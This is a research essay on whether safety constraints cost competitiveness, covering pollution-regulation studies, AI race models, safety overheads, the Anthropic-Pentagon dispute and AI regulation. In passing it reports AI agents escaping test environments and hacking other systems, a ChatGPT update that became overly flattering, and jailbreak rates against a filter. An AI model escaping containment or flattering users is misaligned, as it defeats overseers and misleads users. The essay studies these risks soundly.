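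They involve little competition, either. A country that doesn't spray the atmosphere to cool the planet doesn't fall behind one that does, because both get cooler. Companies developing Covid vaccines mostly worked under similar ethical rules, so no major rival gained an advantage by infecting volunteers. Most of what people gave up was therefore an absolute loss rather than a competitive one.

Nuclear power comes closer to a competitive test, since a country that gives it up may have to pay more for electricity than its neighbours. Countries differed in how much restraint they showed. AI Impacts notes that France gets 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany, which got 30 percent in 2010, was about to close its last plants in April 2023. Italy rejected nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster but has since changed its mind, according to The European's *Italy's nuclear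 return marks a victory for reason over fear*, an opinion piece in favour of the change.

The project can't show that restraint is common, because the researchers looked specifically for cases of restraint. To estimate how common it is, they would need a list of tempting technologies drawn up without knowing what happened to each one. In a separate project, Maas, who works on AI governance, has assembled about 160 candidate cases, but many need much more investigation, and they were also selected as possible examples of restraint.

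Such a list can also include cases where there was no restraint. AI Impacts names biological weapons "in some countries and at some times" among the candidates it has not investigated. In 1985, a researcher compiling such a list could easily have included the Soviet Union, which was secretly running a biological weapons program.

### What the injured party could withhold

Port control worked better than the London Protocol, even though violations were easy to see in both cases. European inspectors could see a rusting tanker, and everyone could see that submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. A port can deny a shipowner something valuable, whereas Britain had little left to deny Germany in 1940 because the two countries were already fully at war. The United States could still withdraw its neutrality, and the German orders spared its ships.

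Western governments had leverage over the Soviet Union in the 1970s: Zilinskas quotes Leonid Brezhnev telling colleagues in 1971 that their country needed Western credits, agriculture and technology. But those governments could not threaten to withhold them over a weapons programme they had not discovered. Concealment also protected Boeing when it kept information about the 737 MAX from the FAA, and Strategic Air Command when it left its missile codes at zero.

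How much a country gives up by obeying a constraint is a poor guide to whether it will cheat. Biological weapons were worth little to a nuclear power, but the generals and scientists who ran the Soviet programme benefited from it even if their country didn't. The size of the sacrifice matters more to countries that obey. The United States went 17 years without learning how badly the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and suffered no visible disadvantage. But if American submarines had let Japan's lone freighters and tankers pass in the Second World War, American troops would have landed on islands whose defenders had more food, fuel and ammunition.

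## Do strict rules usually make firms less competitive?

Aircraft, drugs, warheads and submarines are only a few cases, and most are famous because something went unusually well or badly. Economists have broader evidence on what happens when a government imposes an expensive rule on some firms but not their rivals. Most of this evidence concerns pollution, and the largest studies use records from millions of firms.

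A pollution rule resembles a safety constraint in that a firm has to spend money on equipment, such as a chimney filter, that prevents harm but produces nothing it can sell. Customers gain little, since steel from a cleaner mill is no better than any other steel, so *g* is close to zero. The rule usually applies where a factory stands, not where its goods are sold, so a foreign rival, unlike a foreign drug company, can ignore the rule and still reach the same customers. That puts *p* close to zero too, and the firm should suffer a competitive loss of nearly the full *c*. Pollution rules are therefore a harder test than certification or drug trials, except that they cost firms mostly money, whereas certification and trials also take years.

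### The Porter hypothesis

Some scholars doubt that *c* is a cost. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argued that well-designed rules push firms into innovations that can repay the cost of complying, sometimes more than fully. Economists now distinguish two versions of this claim, known as the Porter hypothesis. In the weak form, strict rules lead firms to innovate more in cleaner technology. In the strong form, the innovation more than repays the cost, so a firm under strict rules can overtake foreign rivals that have none.

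The evidence in 1995 consisted of stories about individual companies. When regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, Dow redesigned its process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker facing closure for breaking its discharge permits, installed a water-recycling system that cost less than half as much as a conventional treatment plant and saved over $115,000 a year.

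Many economists found this hard to believe, because a firm that wants profits should already have made any change that pays for itself in six weeks. Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited time and information, and they cited Green Lights, a voluntary government programme that advised companies on efficient lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. This is good evidence that firms overlook savings, but it doesn't show that they need a strict rule to find them, because Green Lights offered advice.

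The stories could also be exceptions. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that the economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney compared official national totals for spending and savings in a reply published alongside the 1995 article. Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992 and recovered less than $2 billion in savings. Official surveys probably miss some savings, because a firm may not connect a better process with the rule that prompted it. Even if the surveys missed nine-tenths of the savings, the full amount would have covered less than a fifth of the spending.

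Porter and van der Linde conceded that innovation does not always cover the cost of compliance, especially at first. They wanted regulation partly because it stops a company from gaining an advantage by avoiding the investment while its competitors are still learning. The hockey players wanted a helmet rule for the same reason, and that reason holds even if the strong form of the Porter hypothesis is wrong.

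### American factories under the Clean Air Act

If cleaner processes usually paid for themselves, strict rules would raise productivity, the amount a factory produces from given labour, equipment and materials. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) tested this in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, using a feature of American law that resembles an experiment. Each year the government judges every county's air against national standards for several pollutants. If a county fails the standard for one pollutant, factories in the industries that emit most of it face much stricter rules than other factories in the county.

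Greenstone and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million yearly factory records from 1972 to 1993 to compare each polluting factory with itself before and after its county's status changed. They used the county's cleaner factories to allow for local booms and slumps. The comparison was also more reliable because wind can carry pollution hundreds of miles, so some counties failed for reasons unrelated to their own industry.

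Strict rules lowered productivity at polluting factories by 2.6 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the records gave revenue rather than quantity, so a factory that made less but charged more looked as efficient as before. The hardest-hit factories may also have closed and dropped out of the data, since polluting factories were about 10 percent more likely to close in a given year under the strict rules. After correcting for both problems, Greenstone and colleagues put the loss at 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, which equalled 8.8 percent of all manufacturing profits.

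A few results went the other way. Productivity rose by 2.5 percent at pulp and paper mills, and carbon monoxide rules seem to have helped oil refineries. But the strong form isn't true of these factories in general.

A loss of 4.8 percent is larger than it sounds, because profits are usually a small part of sales. Suppose a factory spends $92 to make goods that it sells for $100. If the same spending produces 4.8 percent fewer goods and prices stay the same, its profit falls from $8 to $3.20.

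### Trade, location and jobs

Lower productivity need not mean lost customers. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed two decades of research on what happened to regulated firms and found real but small losses, concentrated in a few industries. These are some of the results they collected:

| Outcome | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
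| Trade | US industries, 1977–1986 | A 1 percent rise in pollution-control costs went with 0.4 percent more net imports from Mexico and 0.6 percent more from Canada |
| Trade | 42 countries, 1996–2011 | A 10 percent wider gap in energy prices raised imports by 0.2 percent |
| Location | New York State counties, 1980–1990 | Strictly regulated counties attracted nearly 63 percent fewer relocating factories |
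| Investment abroad | US multinationals in strictly regulated counties | Foreign assets rose by 5.3 percent and foreign output by 9 percent |
| Jobs | Strictly regulated US counties, 1972–1987 | A loss of about 590,000 jobs, or 3.4 percent of manufacturing employment |
| Innovation | Firms in the EU's carbon market | 30 percent more innovation in low-carbon technology |

Strict rules have a very large effect on where factories locate within New York State, but studies comparing whole states often find no effect. Neighbouring counties have similar workers, roads and customers, so a difference in the rules can decide where a factory goes. Between distant places, other differences matter more. Some of the 590,000 jobs also moved to American counties with cleaner air, so the country lost fewer than that.

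According to IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, one early reason for national environmental standards was to stop states from relaxing their own rules to attract industry. Congress later tightened the rules for new factories in clean areas too. Members' votes depended more on their constituents' economic interests than on their own environmental views. The main beneficiaries were established industrial and coal companies in the East, which already faced such constraints and had an interest in imposing them on rivals.

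### Newer tests

*Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area* (Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly three million firms in six countries between 2003 and 2019. It examines whether heavy polluters did worse than cleaner firms in the five years after their country's score rose on an index that rates environmental policies from 0 to 6. Few small firms publish their emissions, so the researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate emissions from company accounts, which makes the division between clean and dirty firms less reliable.

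A large tightening reduced heavy polluters' productivity growth by a third on average over the five years. For example, a firm whose productivity would otherwise have grown 0.9 percent a year would grow 0.6 percent instead, and end the period about 1.5 percent less productive than it would have been. Emission limits and similar standards reduced productivity growth more than taxes and tradable permits did. Subsidies for green technology raised productivity after a temporary dip.

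Very large polluters did better than the rest, and their productivity was growing three years after the rules tightened. Benatti and colleagues attribute this to their easier access to finance and greater research experience. Large drug companies also coped with FDA regulation better than small ones.

The weak form of the hypothesis has much more support. In a companion paper, *The impact of environmental regulation on clean innovation*, the same team found that heavy polluters patented more clean technology after rules tightened, without patenting less of anything else. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues pooled 58 papers in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* and also found that regulation increased green innovation. These inventions might take more than five years to raise productivity, in which case the European figures would make regulation look worse for productivity than it is.

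Studies of whole countries give a more favourable picture than studies of firms. Cohen and Tubb (2018) gathered over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found both positive and negative effects, with positive ones more common for countries and regions. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) fits that pattern. Across the 48 countries it covers, environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones.

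Strict rules may raise average productivity partly because weak firms close. If three firms of equal size produce 8, 10 and 12 units per worker and the first closes, the average rises from 10 to 11 although neither remaining firm has improved. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, studied a Chinese rule from the late 1990s and found that productivity rose by 5 percent among regulated firms in less polluting industries. The gain came partly from closures, and also from better technology and a shift of production between firms. A country may welcome this gain, but the firms that closed lost their entire business.

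### Why most losses are small

Compliance usually costs little compared with a firm's other expenses. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that American factories spent an average of 0.4 percent of their turnover on environmental rules in 2005, and that paper, steel and oil refining spent about 1 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 4.8 percent productivity loss that Greenstone and colleagues found. The years differ, and Greenstone and colleagues looked only at polluters under the strictest rules, but spending surveys may also miss costs such as managers' time or the inefficiency of a production process chosen to satisfy the regulator.

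Moving to escape a rule is expensive. A steelmaker can't move its furnaces, and it may depend on nearby customers, suppliers and skilled workers. Foreign rivals often face rules too, so only part of the cost of complying puts a firm at a disadvantage. In 2000, manufacturers in nine countries across Europe, North America and Asia devoted between 1 percent (Taiwan) and 5 percent (Canada) of their capital spending to pollution control.

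Firms can also pass some of the cost on to their customers. Ready-mixed concrete is too heavy to carry far, so a plant competes mainly with neighbours under the same rules. Greenstone and colleagues found that strict rules raised concrete prices by 2.7 percent and barely changed the plants' revenue for a given amount of labour and materials, so builders bore most of the loss.

Strict rules hurt makers of basic chemicals and aluminium more than an average across all industries shows. These firms use a great deal of energy, and if they raise prices, their customers can buy an almost identical product from abroad. Strict air-quality rules reduced productivity at American organic chemical plants by about 17 percent, far more than in any other industry that Greenstone and colleagues examined, and by 6.3 percent at plants making metals such as aluminium and copper. When British Columbia taxed carbon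 and its neighbours did not, total employment rose by about 2 percent, but employment in basic chemicals fell by 30 percent.

### When a small lead decides everything

Studies of pollution rules estimate how far behind a regulated firm falls, but the harm this does depends on the kind of competition. In most markets, a factory that is 5 percent less efficient than its rival keeps most of its customers. In a race with a single prize, a small disadvantage can mean losing everything. A sprinter who is 1 percent slower than an equally consistent rival, for example, loses nearly every race. Some people see the development of advanced AI as this kind of race.

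The effect on competitiveness also depends on whether a rule reduces output, slows growth or causes delay. A factory that loses 4.8 percent of its output once, in an industry where productivity grows by 2 percent a year, falls about two and a half years behind its rivals. If productivity doubled every year, the same loss would put it only 26 days behind. A one-year delay would leave a firm 2 percent behind in the slow industry, but with half its rivals' productivity in the fast one. Slower growth, as in the earlier example of two parties growing at different rates, also does far more damage in a fast industry. The American estimates mostly cover lost output, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a constraint that delays a developer.

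The few leading firms may matter more in such a race than the average firm. The European results are mildly encouraging, since the largest polluters did best, and IZA World of Labor cites a study in which the EU's carbon market sped up productivity growth at technologically advanced firms and slowed it at others. But a firm that is ahead of smaller firms under the same rules may still fall behind an equally advanced rival that doesn't face them.

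Governments also tend to regulate industries less strictly when those industries would lose most to foreign competitors. Dechezleprêtre and Sato give this as one possible reason why researchers find such small effects. If this is the reason, the data contain few cases in which a government imposed a very expensive rule on firms with strong rivals who didn't have to follow it, and the losses in those cases could be much larger than the average.

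## Does safety cost AI developers their place in the race?

Leading AI developers could face costly precautions that equally strong rivals skip, a combination that is rare in the pollution data. Researchers modelled such a race years before the companies had much of a record to examine.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

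The outcome depends partly on enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The outcome also depends on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

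If two teams with that range and an enmity of 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, its chance of causing a disaster rises by 0.01, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain exceeds the loss until *s* falls to 0.5.

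Both teams therefore stop at a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Neither gains an advantage, since if both took full precautions, each would still win half the races with no risk of disaster. In general, with *n* teams, enmity *e* and capabilities between 0 and *µ*, the safety level is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose both teams can see each other's capability. The weaker team has nothing to lose at an enmity of 1, so it would drop every precaution if that could win the race. The leader has to lower its own safety until even this would not be enough, which means its safety level equals its lead. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Two randomly chosen teams are a third apart on average, so the overall risk is 67 percent. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

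| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Stronger enmity always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

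In this race, gaining a unit of safety always means giving up a unit of speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the size of this sacrifice vary. They call it the safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The exponent *α* measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, and *β* measures the same for performance. A third exponent, *θ*, measures how much harder it becomes to stay safe as performance rises.

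Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more dangerous if it is above. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a fall in price lets it buy four times as much computing power, which it divides between safety and performance in the same proportions as before. If *θ* is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 93 percent. If *θ* is 2, the chance falls to 82 percent, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it.

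A government could also subsidize one developer. A modest subsidy can increase the danger, even when it goes to a developer somewhat more cautious than its rivals. A very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, because rivals can't catch up and the developer is free to concentrate on safety.

### Why laboratories hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why competing laboratories would go faster than is in their own interest. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

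Each of the three laboratories has three reasons to hurry. It wants its money sooner, it counts only its own third of the losses its speed might cause, and finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan expresses each reason as the reduction in risk that a laboratory would require to wait another month. Risk here is cumulative, so 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year. Wanting the money sooner accounts for 0.25 percent, the uncounted losses for 0.5 percent and competition for the prize for 7.5 percent. A racing laboratory therefore refuses to wait a month unless the delay reduces the risk by about 8.3 percent, whereas the three laboratories deciding together would wait for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

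| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to maximize their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If each laboratory already had to count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest and the failure to count all of that danger multiply each other's effects, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

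If just one laboratory follows the common rule, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring. By Gan's formulas, that laboratory would finish about 49 months after its rivals, and its chance of winning would drop from one in three to about one in 80. Finishing a year late would halve its chance, to 17 percent.

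These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, the contest explains less than half of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal. The finding about lone restraint depends less on the exact figures because it follows from rivals being able to win the prize by getting there earlier.

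Experiments can test whether people respond to a race as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who each ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money. But the winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

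Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe rival could expect about 109 units under the lowest cap but only 12 under the highest. Participants often chose Unsafe even under the highest cap.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent one, and that appetite for risk would explain who chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Looking for other patterns, they found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when their rival had just chosen it. When both had just played Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead.

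The finding that players copy a rival's Unsafe choice is, for now, better supported than the effect of position, which gives the study its title. The effect of position is statistically significant only when the analysis also controls for players' first choices, and the estimated effect is slightly reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. Both patterns need a new experiment designed to test them.

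### What safety has cost so far

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most influential safety techniques, made AI easier to sell, although the race models generally assume that safety slows a developer down. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the technique let them train a system without writing down exactly what it should do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, to produce InstructGPT.

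People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. The additional training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Scores fell on several standard tests, including some of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into the additional training recovered most of the loss. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later in 2022.

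Like dynamite, InstructGPT was safer and was also what customers wanted. But customers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which safety helps businesses win customers. One company supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies spend more on preventing such errors than would maximize their combined profit, because the agency with fewer errors takes sales from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the whole benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes that developers can add safety training without making the model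 less useful.

Recent measurements show that the effect of safety training on a model's abilities depends on the method. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. When the training examples contained only curt refusals, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points. When the examples included reasoning, accuracy fell by only about 7 points, but roughly half of the harmful answers remained. A large company can usually do better because it can mix safety examples with plenty of other training material, as OpenAI did in 2022.

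Developers can also add a filter without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested a filter that Anthropic built to screen requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. The filter reduced the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that adds about 1 percent to the computation.

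If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a 24 percent overhead sets a company back by less than two months of growth, and a 1 percent overhead by less than three days. These setbacks are small even in a fast race, but they cover only particular safeguards on a finished model. Nobody has published a comparable figure for holding back a model until its makers understand it, and a long delay would set a company back much further.

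Legal protection might offset some of the expense of safety work. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough records of this work can give a developer a competitive advantage. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable as well as what was usual. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner was held responsible for lacking a working radio even though most tugs had none. A company that ignored a voluntary AI standard could also be found negligent, and following the standard would give it a defence. Research on nuclear security found that good records can also make insurance and financing easier to get. The argument is weakest for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident, but the cap doesn't reduce the harm.

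### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two then disagreed over how Anthropic's Claude models could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

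After months of talks failed, defense secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. President Trump banned the company throughout the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That would be at least ten times the value of the contract, so most of the damage came from the government's penalty rather than from losing the contract.

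Courts have disagreed about whether the penalty was legal. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The judge called the designation unlawful retaliation and found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" AI might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. General Lemnitzer had raised much the same objection to locks on nuclear weapons.

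Kennedy had rewarded the services for accepting locks, but Hegseth penalized Anthropic for keeping a constraint, and a competitor was ready to take its place. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said that its agreement, too, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the agreement works that way in practice, Anthropic lost the business more for insisting on the right to refuse uses than for the particular uses it refused.

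Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. In April the company reported annualized revenue above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The penalty did not drive the company out of the race, though most of the growth presumably came from demand for its coding tools, and nobody can say how much larger it would have been without the dispute.

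Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm from government actions and attitudes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made the share offering public on October 26. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also gives investors a less usual warning, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders will now have a financial interest in how the company weighs these business risks against the risks to humanity.

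### Promises that depend on rivals

Google gave up a Pentagon project in 2018 after employees protested, and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. In the announcement, two Google executives described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

Other companies reserved the right to loosen their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability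 without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's additional contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised in that case to press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral pledge, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The prospect of falling behind was enough to change the policy before any rival had defeated Anthropic, as Bostrom had predicted in his 2004 essay for a state that protects inefficient ways of life.

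A careful company can limit its competitive loss by promising to keep a safeguard only while its rivals do, because it can drop the safeguard once a rival gains by going without it. But every such promise then depends on the least careful developer. If five companies make this promise, one defector releases the other four. The defector loses little when the others drop the safeguard too, so the condition does not deter it.

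In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled developers who may agree to work safely and are slowed down as a penalty if they break the agreement. Those who never agreed remain free to take risks. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, developers left to themselves choose speed when society would prefer safety. Below that range society prefers speed too, and above it developers choose safety without an agreement. The agreements made developers safer within the range without holding back useful work below it.

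*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that sanctioning every risk-taker can hold back such work. Rewarding safe developers with help that speeds them up avoided this problem in several of the situations studied. The companies' clauses provide neither a sanction nor a reward.

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The two positions are consistent because, in Gan's model, a limit is also far more effective when companies share it than when one adopts it alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether profit-seeking companies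 could keep to such a pace without government enforcement.

In one model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If either firm moves ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Keeping pace with safety research lowers their growth by 5 percentage points, so both are better off slowing down together if racing carries a constant disaster risk above 5 percent a year.

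Each firm must also resist the temptation to get ahead. Both firms race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

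This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous. They assume that teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms watch each other continuously and can sprint when a rival does, which makes sprinting less attractive. AI companies release models repeatedly over many years, so continuous observation describes them better, although their strongest models are often still secret.

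Governments may be less willing to slow down than companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. If two states each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 percent.

### Whom the current rules leave unbound

The European Union's AI Act is the nearest AI equivalent of the rules for foreign drugs and ships. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The strictest duties apply to the most capable models. According to Kierans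 and colleagues, the law presumes a model is in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Exclusion from the EU market is a stronger threat than a fine. For example, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most €600 million, but exclusion would cost it €4 billion in turnover a year. Few companies, wherever they are based, would risk that to save money on testing.

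The Act does not apply to developers with no business in the EU or to purely military systems. It may also not cover what companies do with models before selling them. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the law.

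That gap could matter more for AI than for drugs or aircraft. An unapproved drug earns its maker almost nothing, but an unreleased AI can speed up its maker's own research. A company could therefore gain a lead over its competitors with a model that no European customer has used.

In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't bind Chinese developers. It also doesn't mention the speed of development, so its signers can go as fast as they like. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent when every laboratory raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent,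 but the laboratories also race harder.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) named four organizations that will each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

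Unlike the FAA, which can keep an aircraft from flying, these evaluators can only embarrass a company. Their reports could still help rivals trust one another's restraint, which is what the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need. But Anthropic and OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily, and neither arrangement obliges a competitor to do the same.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, covers more of the world but requires less. Its signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but without deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web (November 2026). France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Google and Meta have made similar promises at the White House. Chinese developers must follow China's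 AI regulations, and the EU's if they do business there. But some publish their models for anyone to download, and European regulators would struggle to keep those models out of the market.

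## Where does the comparison with superintelligence fail?

Regulators can test a downloadable AI model and find out roughly what it does, even if they can't keep it out of their market. They might not be able to learn even that much about a superintelligence. The constraints that lasted in aviation, medicine and war had favourable conditions, and a machine that outthinks its owners could remove several of those conditions at once.

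| What helped a constraint to last | An earlier case |
|---|---|
| An authority stood above the competitors | The FAA could ground Boeing's aircraft |
| Failures were visible and survivable | Drug deaths in 1937 led to the law of 1938 |
| The cost stayed limited | American factories spent 0.4 percent of turnover on environmental rules |
| The product could not act to change its rules | A pill can't lobby Congress, though its maker can |
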